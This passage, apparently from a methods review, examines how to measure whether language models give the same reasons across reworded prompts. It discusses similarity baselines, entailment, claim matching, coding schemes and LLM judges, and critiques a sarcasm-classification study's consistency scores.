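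Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, compared the reasons that models and a human rater gave for their scores on 30 student essays, and found a pattern that may reflect this weakness. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, the average embedding similarity was 0.574 when the two scores matched and 0.622 when they were one point apart. For GPT-3.5, it rose more, from 0.460 to 0.544. Before computing the embeddings, the researchers removed function words using a standard list that contains "not", so "not clear" would have become "clear". The pattern could also arise because two raters can notice the same fault but disagree about how many points to deduct for it. Thirty essays are too few to tell these explanations apart.

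### The missing zero

Unlike alpha, a raw similarity of 0.7 has no chance level for comparison, and published scales disagree about what it means. *New Exam Security Questions in the AI Era* (2025), which looks for exam questions that are too alike, calls embedding similarities of 0.65–0.79 "high". Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, describe 0.6–0.8 as partial overlap and treat the measure as only a coarse sign of shared topic.

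The same difficulty affects BERTScore. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) describes a score of 0.85 as misleadingly high for a translation with the opposite sentiment. But if the model used for scoring had a baseline of 0.83, that score would be close to the average for unrelated sentences.

The usual level of similarity also depends on the type of question. Siebers and Frantz had four models answer 44 questions about one research paper. The average similarity between models was 0.67 for answers to descriptive questions and 0.47 for answers to "why" questions. The gap was almost the same when they ran a single model repeatedly. A rationale answers a "why" question, so fairly low similarity across wordings may be normal even when the wording has no effect.

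A researcher can supply the missing zero by also measuring the similarity of rationales that belong to different items. Let *S*ᵢ be the average similarity within an item and *S*₀ the average between items. Then

corrected similarity = (*S*ᵢ − *S*₀)/(1 − *S*₀)

This correction has the same form as kappa and the BERTScore rescaling. If similarity could only be 0 or 1, the calculation would be almost the same as alpha's. Suppose *S*ᵢ is 0.80. The corrected score is 0.56 if rationales for different items have an average similarity of 0.55, but only 0.20 if they average 0.75.

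Both rationales in a between-item pair should be for the same label, because such rationales often share stock phrases. For example, a model might explain its label for a photograph of a flooded campsite captioned "Happy holidays!" with "The cheerful greeting is at odds with the picture of a flooded campsite." The Jaccard similarity between this and A's rationale about the car is 0.71, compared with 0.10 for the paraphrase. Each pair should also combine two wordings, such as wording A on one item and wording B on another, to match the main comparison in every other respect.

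This control doesn't account for shared topic. Rationales for the car picture are likely to mention a car, a repair or a greeting whatever reason they give, and rationales for other pictures mostly won't. A model that gave a new reason every time could therefore score well above *S*₀. A stricter control uses a rationale that gives a different reason for the same item and label. A researcher could write this rationale or request it from the model.

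The top of the scale needs a reference point too, because two good explanations of the same reason seldom score 1. Repeating the identical prompt provides one:

| Pairs of rationales | What they are likely to share |
|---|---|
| Random sentences from the web | The language |
| Different items, same label | Also the task and its stock phrases |
| Same item and label, deliberately different reasons | Also the topic |
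| Same item, identical prompt repeated | Usually also the reason |

Suppose the average similarity between rationales is 0.88 for repeated prompts, 0.80 for reworded prompts, and 0.55 for same-label pairs from different items. Repeated prompts then score 0.33 above the different-item baseline, and rewording removes 0.08 of that, or about a quarter. This fraction is much more informative than 0.80 alone, but it doesn't show whether the model's reasons changed or only its phrasing.

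### Two studies without the controls

*MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta et al., 2025) used embedding similarity to test whether GPT-4.1's medical reasoning changes with a patient's pronouns. The study took 2,000 medical questions, wrote versions of each with he, she and they pronouns, and then removed one important symptom or condition at a time. This produced about 23,000 cases per version.

| Versions compared | Mean similarity | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
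|---|---|---|---|
| Original and swapped | 0.844 | 0.729 | 0.929 |
| Swapped and they/them | 0.847 | 0.730 | 0.931 |
| They/them and original | 0.856 | 0.745 | 0.938 |

Unlike rewording a prompt, swapping a pronoun changes a fact about the patient, and sex sometimes matters medically. For most of the questions, though, the answer and the reason presumably shouldn't change, so the method would also work for equivalent prompts.

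Ghosh and colleagues describe the similarity as high overall, but they don't report repeated runs of the same prompt or a comparison with other cases. GPT-4.1 often began by restating the patient's details, which would make any two answers about that patient look alike. The mean of 0.85 could therefore reflect either stable reasoning or the repeated details.

The researchers also read 200 pairs from around the 5th percentile of each comparison and categorized the differences. In 162–167 of the 200, the model changed which symptom or condition it treated as decisive. In a similar number, it changed the order of its reasoning steps or priorities, and some pairs could show both changes. Only 5–12 had a change of tone. Low scores in this study therefore mostly reflected real differences, with some false alarms.

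One pair concerned a retired shipbuilder with lung disease. The model attributed the disease to asbestos in one version and to earlier radiation treatment in the other. It also chose different answers, as it did in three of the four example pairs the paper prints. If these examples came from the sample near the 5th percentile, two rationales can have a similarity of about 0.73, which would be "high" on the exam scale, and still reach different conclusions.

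The pronouns may not explain these three examples. In each, one rationale relies on a finding that the other doesn't report. For a child with breathing trouble, one answer cites a revealing chest X-ray, while the other describes the X-ray as "not shown". The two prompts may have had different findings removed, in which case the model was right to change its reasoning. It would be useful to check how many other low-scoring pairs have this problem.

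Reading only low-scoring pairs also misses pairs that score high but give different reasons. A rationale that reversed one crucial claim and repeated everything else would probably score above 0.9, and nobody read pairs in that range. A better check would sample pairs from the whole range of scores.

Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models read the question-and-answer part of 1,946 company earnings calls, rate each call on measures such as sentiment and political risk, and justify their ratings. On sentiment, the average rank correlation between two models' ratings was 0.85, but the average embedding similarity of their justifications was 0.69. Across all the measures, embedding similarity ranged from 0.41 to 0.73 and Jaccard similarity from 0.15 to 0.31.

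Boustanifar and Mansouri conclude that agreement on scores can hide differences in interpretation. That is plausible, but comparing 0.85 with 0.69 doesn't establish it. A rank correlation of 0 means no relation between two sets of ratings, but the study doesn't report a similar baseline for text similarity, such as how similar justifications for different calls would be. Two models could also give the same reason in different styles, which could lower their text similarity. The study also doesn't measure inter-prompt consistency, because it varied the model and kept the prompt fixed.

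The result for political risk shows why the comparison needs a same-label control. Political risk had the highest embedding similarity, 0.73, but the models in that analysis scored more than half of the calls zero. A model may justify a zero by writing little more than that nobody mentioned politics, and such justifications would be similar for any two calls. Reading individual cases revealed more. For a call by the retailer Best Buy, an OpenAI model and Alibaba's Qwen both cited the discussion of tariffs, but the OpenAI model rated the political risk at 0.75 and Qwen rated it at 0.

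### Ranking rationales instead of reading raw scores

A different way to get a zero is to use only the order of the similarities. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations to rate the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions and 15 hypothetical reforms. Each configuration repeated the task in two daily runs over 30 days. Each judgement came with a comment of at most 100 characters. Vasilyev then tested whether one set of comments could be used to find another, much as a search engine finds documents:

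1. Take one chatbot's 30 comments on an item, one from each day, and average their vectors to form a query.
2. Rank another chatbot's comments on all the items by their similarity to the query. For the presidential actions there are 1,200 comments, of which 30 are about the right item. To measure run-to-run consistency, use comments from the same chatbot's other daily run.
3. Calculate the average precision. At the position of each correct comment, find the share of comments up to that point that are correct, then average these shares. If there were only two correct comments, ranked first and third, the result would be (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83.

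A random ranking would score about 1/40 = 0.025 for the actions and 1/15 = 0.067 for the reforms. Using a chatbot's comments to find its own comments from the other run gave an average score of 0.92–0.95, depending on the similarity measure. Using them to find a different chatbot's comments gave lower averages of 0.74–0.80 for the reforms and 0.80–0.84 for the actions.

The method avoids some of the problems with raw scores because stretching or squeezing the similarity scale doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't matter if unrelated texts already score 0.83. It also let Vasilyev compare a measure based on shared words directly with three embedding models, and largely the same pairs of chatbots came out as most alike under all four. On the reforms, the shared-word measure did slightly better than the embeddings in comparisons between chatbots (0.80 against 0.74–0.77), probably because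 comments on different reforms often discuss growth and institutions, so they are close in meaning but differ in their specific terms.

Topic remains a problem, as Vasilyev acknowledges. The chatbots rated one action, the expansion of parole and asylum admissions, positive in 54% of responses and negative in 29%. The positive and negative comments presumably gave different reasons, but the method counts them all as correct because they concern the same item. Averaging 30 comments into one query can also hide the fact that a chatbot alternates between two reasons. A high score therefore shows that comments are specific to their items, but not that they give the same reason.

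Style also affects the results. Mistral's chatbot changed partway through the month, and its comments became three to four times longer. Its two runs scored 0.88 on the actions, compared with 0.96–0.97 for the other chatbots. Some of that difference may come from mixing short and long comments, regardless of the reasons in them.

Vasilyev varied the day, the run, the order of the items and the chatbot, but used only one prompt for the actions and one for the reforms. To measure rationale agreement, a researcher could use each rationale from wording A as a query to search the rationales from wording B, then compare the result with a search of a second run of A. Using single rationales as queries would keep averaging from hiding changes. She could also restrict the search to items with the same label and add, as wrong answers, rationales that give a different reason for the same item. The score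 would then depend more on shared reasons than on shared topics, but someone would first have to decide which reasons are different, by checking entailment or asking human coders.

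## Comparing the reasons themselves: claims, cited evidence and judged sameness

Two rationales could count as giving the same reason if they reach the same conclusion, cite the same evidence, draw the same inference from it, or give each piece of evidence the same weight. Rationales often meet some of these criteria but not others.

### Four criteria for the same reason

Wording A's original rationale for the car picture is that the contrast between a romantic holiday and a car repair makes the greeting ironic. The table compares this rationale with five others.

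| Other rationale | Conclusion | Evidence | Inference | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sarcastic.** A garage is an odd place for a romantic greeting, so the writer is being ironic. | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| **Sarcastic.** Anyone who spends a romantic holiday getting a car repaired must be lonely, so the greeting is bitter. | Same | Same | Different | Same |
| **Sarcastic.** The greeting clashes with the car repair, and "to me" sounds like a grumble. | Same | One addition | One addition | Not stated |
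| **Sarcastic.** "To me" gives the grumble away, and the clash with the car repair only confirms it. | Same | One addition | One addition | Different |
| **Non-sarcastic.** The contrast between a romantic holiday and a car repair makes a light joke. | Different | Same | Same until the last step | Same |

Counting two rationales as the same whenever they reach the same conclusion is too weak a criterion, because every pair with matching labels would pass and rationale agreement would just repeat label agreement. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested a similar criterion in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* They removed any stated answer from one model's reasoning and gave the rest to other models. On a set of medical calculations, this raised the share of matching answers from 25% to as much as 66%, though some of the matching answers were wrong. The test shows whether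 a rationale leads other models to a particular answer, but two quite different rationales could lead them to the same one.

Comparing evidence has the opposite problem, because the same cue can support any label. In an example from Riedler and colleagues, annotators judged the statement that "the pitbulls" were snarling at each other against a photograph of two snarling black dogs. Two chose entailment, two chose contradiction and one chose neutral. Some accepted the dogs as pitbulls, some said they weren't, and some couldn't tell, but they all relied on the dogs' appearance.

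It is probably most useful to count two rationales as giving the same reason when they cite the same evidence and draw the same point from it, even if they reach different labels. Label agreement already measures differences in the label, so including them here would count one disagreement twice. By this rule, the "light joke" rationale shares A's reason and the "lonely" rationale doesn't.

The weight given to each point in a rationale can matter a great deal. For example, GPT-4.1 changed which symptom it treated as decisive after a pronoun change. But many rationales list several points without ranking them, so it's better to record weighting separately when it is explicit.

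When two rationales share a reason but one adds a second, there is no clear yes-or-no answer to whether they match. The longer rationale covers all of the shorter one, which covers only half of the longer. A researcher can report both coverage figures or give partial credit. If she needs a yes-or-no answer, she should write down the rule for deciding before coding begins.

### The same label for a new reason: VariNLI-VE

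Riedler and colleagues applied a rule much like this one by hand. Their dataset, VariNLI-VE, has 225 statements that were originally labelled neutral with respect to a photograph's caption. Five people judged each statement against both the caption and the photograph, for a total of 2,250 judgements from 21 people.

Disagreement among the five annotators fell on 63 statements and rose on 85 when they went from the caption to the photograph. On another 22, the amount of disagreement stayed the same but the mix of labels changed. These 170 statements supplied the 850 hand-sorted pairs of explanations. In one of the 157 pairs with the same label but a different reason, an annotator answered "contradiction" twice about a girl, first because she was playing and not learning a new program, and then because her parents weren't in the photograph.

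The label stayed the same in 94% of pairs with similar reasons (234 of 248), but the reasons were similar in only 60% of pairs with the same label (234 of 391). Hong and colleagues found the same asymmetry between different people. Part of the asymmetry arises because there are only three labels but many possible reasons. People who read the statement differently may also choose the same label. In one example from *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, two annotators both chose neutral but thought the sentence answered different questions.

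The coding seems fairly reliable. The two coders had 89.1% agreement and a kappa of 0.74, which implies chance agreement of about 58%. This matches what we would expect if they chose only between "similar reason" and "different reason" in the proportions of the full set (248 to 571). If they had chosen among all four combinations of label and reason, chance agreement would have been about 37%. The kappa therefore probably measures agreement on reasons alone and isn't inflated by easy-to-spot label changes.

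The study compares people across two media, not models across prompts. It also has no baseline for repetition, because nobody judged the same caption twice. People may explain an unchanged judgement differently from one day to the next, which could account for some of the 157 changes of reason.

### Entailment between whole rationales

An entailment model estimates the probability that one text makes another true. Two texts that entail each other should have the same meaning, so two-way entailment is a natural test of sameness. Semantic entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty, relies on this test. It is calculated by sampling several answers from the model, grouping those that entail each other, and taking the entropy of the answers' distribution across groups.

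Whole rationales rarely pass the test of entailing each other. "The greeting clashes with the car repair, and 'to me' sounds like a grumble" entails "The greeting clashes with the car repair", but not the other way round, so a single extra point makes two rationales count as different. If no two rationales in a set of eight match, each forms its own group and the entropy reaches its maximum, ln 8.

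Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, ran into this problem with a medical question-answering system that samples eight answers at a time. On one exam dataset, all eight agreed from the start on 746 questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them. Wang et al. suspected that the reasons behind a wrong answer would agree less well. Full rationales were too long for the entailment model and shared so much vocabulary that similar topics hid logical disagreement. They therefore extracted only the concluding claim of each rationale and replaced the grouping with an average over all pairs of claims:

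score = mean of min(*e*ᵢⱼ, *e*ⱼᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢⱼ is the probability that claim *i* entails claim *j*. Eight rationales give 28 pairs. Wang and colleagues call the score "rationale semantic entropy", but a high value means agreement.

A weakness of this approach is that a concluding claim may do little more than restate the answer, and the score then measures only whether the conclusions match. The paper's main result is an AUROC of 0.696 for distinguishing right from wrong consensus, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right consensus scores above a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance). That result combines many signals, so it shows little about how useful entailment is on its own.

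Entailment models also misclassify rationales. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade other models' outputs, used an entailment model to identify which verdict each rationale supported. Human annotators agreed with the entailment model on 72% of 390 rationales (kappa 0.58), but agreed with each other on 92% of the 135 that two of them labelled (kappa 0.88). In Yoruba, the entailment model recovered people's labels from their own rationales only 56% of the time, compared with 81–88% in six other languages. Deciding whether two rationales give the same reason is probably harder than deciding which verdict one supports.

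### Matching claim by claim

Splitting rationales into separate claims allows partial credit. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, define the distance between two claims *c* and *c*′ as

*d* = 1 − ½[*p*(*c* ⇒ *c*′) + *p*(*c*′ ⇒ *c*)]

where *p*(*c* ⇒ *c*′) is the probability that *c* entails *c*′. A program pairs up the claims of two rationales in order, at the lowest total distance, and adds 1 for each claim left over. It then divides the total by the number of claims in the longer rationale. The method compares only rationales that support the model's most common answer.

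Suppose A's rationale has three claims, and another rationale makes the same three in different words and adds a fourth, the grumble. If the matched claims have distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 and the unmatched grumble counts as 1, the total is 1.4 and the distance between the rationales is 1.4/4 = 0.35. The extra claim lowers agreement, but only to 0.65.

Averaging the two directions of entailment is more lenient than taking the minimum. The probability that "The car needs an expensive repair" entails "The car needs a repair" might be 0.95, and the probability of the reverse 0.05. The average would then be 0.50 and the minimum 0.05. The choice depends on whether the researcher regards the expense as a detail, which favors the average, or as a new reason, which favors the minimum.

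A more serious problem is that claims must pair up in order, so two rationales that make the same two unrelated points in opposite orders get a distance close to 1, as if they had nothing in common. This makes little sense for an explanation of a label, though it may be reasonable for the mathematical derivations the method was designed for, where later steps depend on earlier ones. Shukla and colleagues propose a study but report no results, so no one knows how well the score matches human judgement.

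Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, report results for a similar method that uses embeddings instead of entailment. They compared models' step-by-step explanations of the same answer in seven languages. They matched each sentence with its most similar counterpart, much as BERTScore matches words, and then matched whole steps in the same way. They rescaled the similarities so that 0 is the average for sentences about different questions and 1 is roughly the level for a sentence and its own translation, and they scored order separately. When they reversed the steps of a test explanation, the content score barely changed (0.857, compared with 0.827 for a straight translation), while the order score fell from 0.96 to −0.96.

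One question was whether it is safe to wear sandals in snow. The answer was no in both English and Spanish, and both explanations included frostbite and slipping. The English explanation also covered whether thick socks would help, while the Spanish one compared sandals with winter boots. Comparing a single embedding of each whole response gave a similarity of 0.875, while the content score was 0.338.

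Bilingual annotators rated the reasoning in 120 such pairs as the same, partially different or substantially different. The content score's correlation with their ratings was 0.37 for English and Chinese and 0.44 for English and Spanish, compared with −0.07 and 0.03 for whole-response embeddings. Matching by step is clearly better here, but it is still a rough measure of whether the reasoning is the same. Agreement between the annotators was modest (an alpha of 0.41 for Chinese and 0.58 for Spanish), which limits how high any correlation could go. Because the method still relies on embeddings, it could also match a step with its negation.

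Sun and colleagues also reworded some questions in English for two of the models. On 272 of 337 questions, explanations for the two English wordings were more alike than explanations in English and in another language. But the researchers didn't repeat any prompt unchanged, so the difference between the English explanations could come from rewording or from chance.

### Coding reasons into categories

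Another option is to sort each rationale into a category, which turns reasons into labels. They can then be compared using raw agreement, or using kappa or alpha, which correct for chance. Pairs of trained coders have applied the eight *LiTEx* categories to three datasets with kappas of 0.79 to 0.86, so people can use the scheme reliably.

However, these categories describe kinds of reasoning rather than specific reasons, so explanations that make almost the same point can fall into different categories. In *LiTEx*, "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" is a logical conflict, while "Tall and short are not the same" is about word meaning. Different reasons can also share a category. In Hong and colleagues' example, two of the annotators rejected the claim that an author's hunches were unrealistic, and both explanations count as inferential knowledge. But one relied on the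 evidence the author gave, and the other on the assumption that people who write about a topic usually know something about it. A list of cues written for the task would be closer to the actual reasons. For sarcasm, it might include a mismatch with the picture, the phrasing of the caption and exaggeration.

Allowing only one code per rationale causes problems when a rationale gives two reasons. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had a language model look for several kinds of reasoning failure in 1,546 wrong answers to mathematics problems, and half of the answers showed more than one kind. A program checked for each kind in a fixed order and kept only the first match. Changing the order moved one kind's share of the failures from 26% to 76%. The same rule would distort measures of rationale agreement. If the rationale for wording A cites mismatch and phrasing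 and the rationale for wording B cites only mismatch, the two count as agreeing when the program checks for mismatch first, but as disagreeing when it checks for phrasing first.

Recording every cue is safer. Suppose two wordings produce the following cues for four items, where M means mismatch and P means phrasing. The overlap is the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of cues.

| Item | Wording A | Wording B | Overlap |
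|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | M | 1 |
| 2 | M, P | M | 0.5 |
| 3 | P | P | 1 |
| 4 | M | P | 0 |

The average overlap is 0.625. Alpha accepts any distance function, so we can use 1 minus the overlap, which gives an observed disagreement of 0.375. The expected disagreement is the average distance over all 28 pairs of the eight sets, which is 0.554, so alpha is 1 − 0.375/0.554 = 0.32. With only two cues in use, much of the overlap would have occurred by chance. Alpha on coded reasons also has the prevalence problem if nearly every rationale cites the same cue.

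Coding by hand is slow, and automatic coding has been less accurate. A small model trained on half of the coded explanations in *LiTEx* matched the human coder's category 70% of the time, and GPT-4o, given definitions and examples, did so 58% of the time. Current models may well do better.

### Highlighted words and feature attributions

In some datasets, annotators highlight the words that support their label. This gives every word a yes-or-no label, so alpha applies, and the overlap expected by chance is also easy to estimate. If two people each highlight 4 of 20 words at random, they will share 0.8 words on average out of about 7.2 that either of them highlighted, an overlap of 0.11.

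Comparing highlights has a validity problem because people can highlight the same words for different reasons, as with the sweatshirt and the tank top. Highlights also poorly capture reasons that depend on something missing from the text. In *LiTEx*, annotators whose reason was absence of mention highlighted very little of the text meant to supply the evidence.

Feature attribution produces something similar without asking for an explanation. A widely used method called SHAP hides different combinations of words from the model and estimates how much each word contributed to the prediction. The resulting numbers, one per word, describe how the model responds to the text, which may differ from the model's written rationale.

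In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) define their Explanation Stability Score as the average cosine similarity between the SHAP attributions for pairs of texts with the same label. On one set of test texts, the score for a BERT sentiment classifier fell from 0.110 to 0.095 when they replaced some words with synonyms.

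The first figure compares pairs of different original texts, and the second compares pairs of different paraphrased texts. Neither compares a text with its own paraphrase, so they don't test consistency under rewording. Two film reviews can be positive for different reasons, one because of the acting and the other because of the plot, so a low score isn't necessarily a fault. Different texts also contain mostly different words, so there is no obvious way to line up their attributions.

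Equivalent prompts allow a better comparison because the item's words stay the same. A researcher can compare each word's attribution under wording A with its attribution under wording B. This requires many model runs per item (Sakib et al. used 100) and access to the label probabilities, which not every commercial model provides.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also judge whether both rationales give the same reason. A good judge could handle paraphrases, negations and added reasons without a fixed list of categories, but judges can be lenient. Sun and colleagues gave a model the same instructions as their annotators, and it never used the "substantially different" rating. It also matched the annotators' consensus less closely than the content score did. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models judged whether extracted rationales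 were sufficient to explain the outcomes of 30 court cases. They reached at best fair agreement with a legal expert, and their judgements of the same document often conflicted.

The judge's instructions can matter more than the choice of model. Beesetty asked Claude Sonnet 5 whether a model had noticed a key detail in a problem and then dropped or misused it. Claude's kappa with a human annotator was 0.147. When Claude was given the human annotators' instructions, kappa rose to 0.636, close to the 0.659 between two groups of people. The two sets of instructions weren't equivalent, since the human version had a narrower definition and a different example. The result still suggests that validating a judge under one prompt doesn't validate it under another.

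Rewording that preserves the meaning seems to do much less harm. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) had three models sort steps of reasoning into categories, then rewrote all the definitions in equivalent words. The models chose the same category as before for 80–89% of the steps, compared with 82–91% when they repeated the task with nothing changed. Rewording therefore lowered each model's consistency by only about 2 to 4 percentage points. Refining the definitions had a far larger effect, raising agreement between models from 34–48% to 75–80%.

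It makes sense to define sameness first, then test the judge on a few hundred human-coded pairs of rationales. Each pair should go to the judge in both orders, in case a rationale's position affects the decision. Shukla and colleagues also require the judge to come from a different model family than the model that produced the reasoning, which reduces the risk that both make the same mistakes.

### Cost, validity and chance

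| Method | Cost | Main threat to validity | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment of whole rationales | Low | One added point breaks the match | None built in |
| Claim-by-claim matching | Low to moderate | The splitting and ordering rules affect the score | Can be estimated from unrelated claims |
| Coded reasons | High by hand | Categories can be too broad or too narrow | Yes, through alpha |
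| Highlighted words | Moderate | The same words can support different reasons | Yes, through alpha |
| Feature attributions | Many model runs per item | They don't describe the written rationale | None built in |
| Language-model judge | Low, plus human coding to validate it | Leniency, and dependence on the definition | Can be estimated from control pairs |

For a large study, a judge checked against human coding is probably the best compromise. Control pairs, which people have already coded as "same reason" or "different reason", can supply the judge's missing reference points. Suppose the judge labels as "same reason" 80% of the pairs from different wordings, 15% of the control pairs coded as different, and 95% of those coded as the same. The estimated share of pairs with the same reason is then (0.80 − 0.15)/(0.95 − 0.15) = 0.81. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the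 control pairs resemble the real ones. If the reasons in the "different" control pairs differ in obvious ways, the judge will make fewer mistakes on them than on the real pairs, and the correction will be too small.

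## Scoring labels and reasons together: the sarcasm study and the problem of selected pairs

Researchers who collect both labels and rationales must decide which rationales to compare when the labels differ. In their sarcasm study of March 2025, Chen and colleagues scored the labels with Krippendorff's alpha and the rationales with BERTScore, and compared two rationales only when their labels matched. This rule is reasonable, but it can give the less consistent of two models the higher rationale score.

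### The design

The study gave 12 open vision-language models the test set of MMSD2.0, a benchmark of captioned images from Twitter. The benchmark labels 1,037 of its 2,409 items as sarcastic and the rest as non-sarcastic. Each model performed four tasks:

- Binary classification: label the item sarcastic or non-sarcastic.
- Three-way classification: the same, with "neutral" as a third option.
- Sarcasm scoring: consider the item from a sarcastic perspective and score that reading from 0 to 1.
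- Literal scoring: do the same from a non-sarcastic perspective.

With three wordings per task, the study produced 346,896 outputs, each with a rationale. The wordings of each task shared the same description, analysis steps and output format, so they are probably equivalent in the practical sense.

The four tasks aren't equivalent. Qwen2-VL-72B labeled the picture of the car under repair non-sarcastic in the binary task and neutral in the three-way task. When the model was prompted for a sarcastic reading, its explanation cited the contrast between Valentine's Day and a mundane repair. When it was prompted for a literal reading, its explanation cited a humorous comparison. Chen and colleagues use this case to show how much task framing matters. It isn't a failure of inter-prompt consistency, because the prompts set different tasks and the study's consistency scores only compare wordings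 of the same task.

The scoring tasks produce numbers, which the researchers converted into labels. A sarcasm score above 0.5 or a literal score below 0.5 counts as "sarcastic", and anything else counts as "non-sarcastic".

### Steadier labels, or just more varied ones?

Alpha was higher for the two classification tasks than for the two scoring tasks. The two models with more than 70 billion parameters were less sensitive to wording than the smaller ones, but SmolVLM and Phi-3.5, with about 2 and 4 billion parameters, were also fairly consistent. The Qwen2-VL models did better than the others at every size. InternVL2-8B labeled every image sarcastic under all three wordings of the binary task, so its alpha there is undefined.

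Chen and colleagues suggest that scoring from an assigned perspective takes more nuanced reasoning, which makes the results less stable. That may be true, but lopsided labels could also produce the pattern. The paper's appendix gives the majority label across the three wordings, and in the scoring tasks most models leaned heavily towards the perspective in the prompt:

| Model | Images with a "sarcastic" majority, sarcasm scoring | Images with a "sarcastic" majority, literal scoring |
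|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 100% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 98.6% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 62.6% | 11.5% |
| InternVL2-76B | 52.3% | 21.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 3.7% | 95.4% |

In the sarcasm-scoring task, most of LLaVA-1.5-13B's labels for every image were "sarcastic." Any image with a "non-sarcastic" label therefore had only one, as in the lopsided grid with an alpha of −0.036. Alpha can't be above 0 in this case, even if rewording changed only one label in a thousand. The researchers mention that alpha can be unstable when one class dominates, but they don't apply this to the difference between tasks.

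The same problem affects the comparison between model sizes. The two largest models used both labels often in the sarcasm-scoring task, which makes a high alpha easier to get. Some smaller models used one label almost every time, so they could have had a low alpha even if they rarely changed labels. Raw agreement would help show how much of the size effect remains.

The row for Llama 3.2 shows a problem with the 0.5 cut-off. This model usually scored both readings below 0.5, so the conversion rule made most images non-sarcastic in one task and sarcastic in the other. Yet it scored the literal reading higher than the sarcastic one on 98% of the images. Computing alpha on the scores themselves, with the interval distance, would have avoided the cut-off.

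SmolVLM's consistency is hard to interpret because many of its labels were missing. There was no majority label for 36% of the images in the sarcasm-scoring task and 39% in the literal one. Three labels with two possible values always have a majority, so each of those images must have been missing at least one label. Images missing all three were excluded from both consistency scores, so SmolVLM's scores cover only images it labeled.

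Two large models are also too few to establish an effect of size. Faghih and colleagues ran a better test, with six sizes of one model family, Qwen 3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The larger versions were more consistent across paraphrases, both with and without long reasoning before the answer. But *ConsistencyAI* (2025), which compared models' factual consistency across demographic groups instead of wordings, found no strong relation with size. The lightweight Qwen-Turbo did better than GPT-4o, although the three most consistent models were all frontier reasoning models. Size probably helps within a family but is a much weaker predictor of consistency across developers.

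### Rationale scores without reference points

The rationale scores mostly fell between about 0.6 and 0.8. They varied more in the scoring tasks than in the classification tasks, and were usually lower. Chen and colleagues describe this range as moderate stability, but they had no baseline to compare it with.

It isn't clear, for instance, whether 0.6 is above the level for unrelated texts, because the paper's description of the metric leaves out which scoring model the researchers used and whether they rescaled its output. If unrelated sentences average 0.83, a rescaled score of 0.6 corresponds to a raw score of 0.93, well above that average. A raw score of 0.6 would be well below it, and would probably have come from a scoring model that gives unrelated sentences a lower average score.

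Shared vocabulary may also account for some of the 0.6 to 0.8. The binary prompt in the paper's appendix tells the model to look for irony, hyperbole and contradiction, and to check whether the text and the image conflict. Rationales for quite different images may well repeat these terms. Comparing rationales for different images with the same label would show how much this matters.

A trivial edit to the prompt, such as an extra line break, would provide a useful upper reference point for similarity. If that edit lowered the similarity to 0.75, a score of 0.72 across real rewordings would be unremarkable. Repeating the identical prompt wouldn't be useful here, because the models ran with greedy decoding and would have returned nearly the same text each time.

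The retries for overlong rationales may also have affected the scores. The word limit started at 150 and fell by ten with each retry, so two rationales for the same image could have had limits of 150 and 40 words. The shorter text can't cover all the points in the longer one, which tends to lower BERTScore. If the limit was very low for all three wordings, the rationales might have had room only for a stock phrase, which would raise the score. This would matter little if retries were rare, but if a model often ran over the limit, its scores would be hard to compare with those of other models.

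*e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021) provides some evidence of how well BERTScore works for explanations of this kind. People rated whether 3,566 explanations written by vision-language models justified the models' answers. The study compared these ratings with ten automatic scores, each of which measured similarity to a human-written explanation. BERTScore had the highest correlation with the ratings across all three datasets, but it was only 0.293. The correlation ranged from 0.431 on a dataset of fairly simple questions about photographs to 0.138 on one of questions about film scenes, which require more speculation.

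A low correlation is partly to be expected, because good explanations can give different reasons. In one of their examples, a girl in a picture is happy "because she has a big smile on her face" or "because her team just scored a goal". A person would accept both, but BERTScore would presumably rate them as fairly different. That low rating would be correct for measuring rationale agreement, since the reasons differ. So the result means that a low score can't be treated as a sign of a bad explanation, but it doesn't show that BERTScore is bad at detecting shared reasons.

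### How discarding pairs changes the score

Chen and colleagues discarded every pair of rationales with different labels. Text similarity is bad at detecting when two rationales argue for opposite conclusions, so keeping these pairs could have rewarded a model for defending both labels with the same sentence pattern.

However, the model also produces the labels, so its inconsistency determines which pairs count. An item contributes three pairs if it gets the same label under all three wordings, but only one if the labels split two to one. Items with inconsistent labels therefore have a third of the weight of the others.

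Suppose two models label ten items under three wordings. On eight easy items, each model's rationales have a similarity of 0.80 across wordings. On two hard items, any two of a model's rationales that support the same label have a similarity of 0.50. Model A never changes a label. Model B's labels split two to one on both hard items, as in the first worked grid, where raw agreement was 0.867 and alpha was 0.742.

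Model A keeps all 30 pairs, so its average is (24 × 0.80 + 6 × 0.50)/30 = 0.740. Model B keeps only one pair for each hard item, so its average is (24 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.50)/26 = 0.777. Model B gets the higher rationale score only because its labels changed on the items where its rationales were least alike. Its rationales are no more alike than Model A's on any item. A reader who saw both metrics might conclude that Model A has steadier labels but Model B has steadier reasons.

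The size of the effect follows from a short formula. Let *m*ᵢ be the number of same-label pairs for item *i*, and *s*ᵢ their average similarity. The score is then

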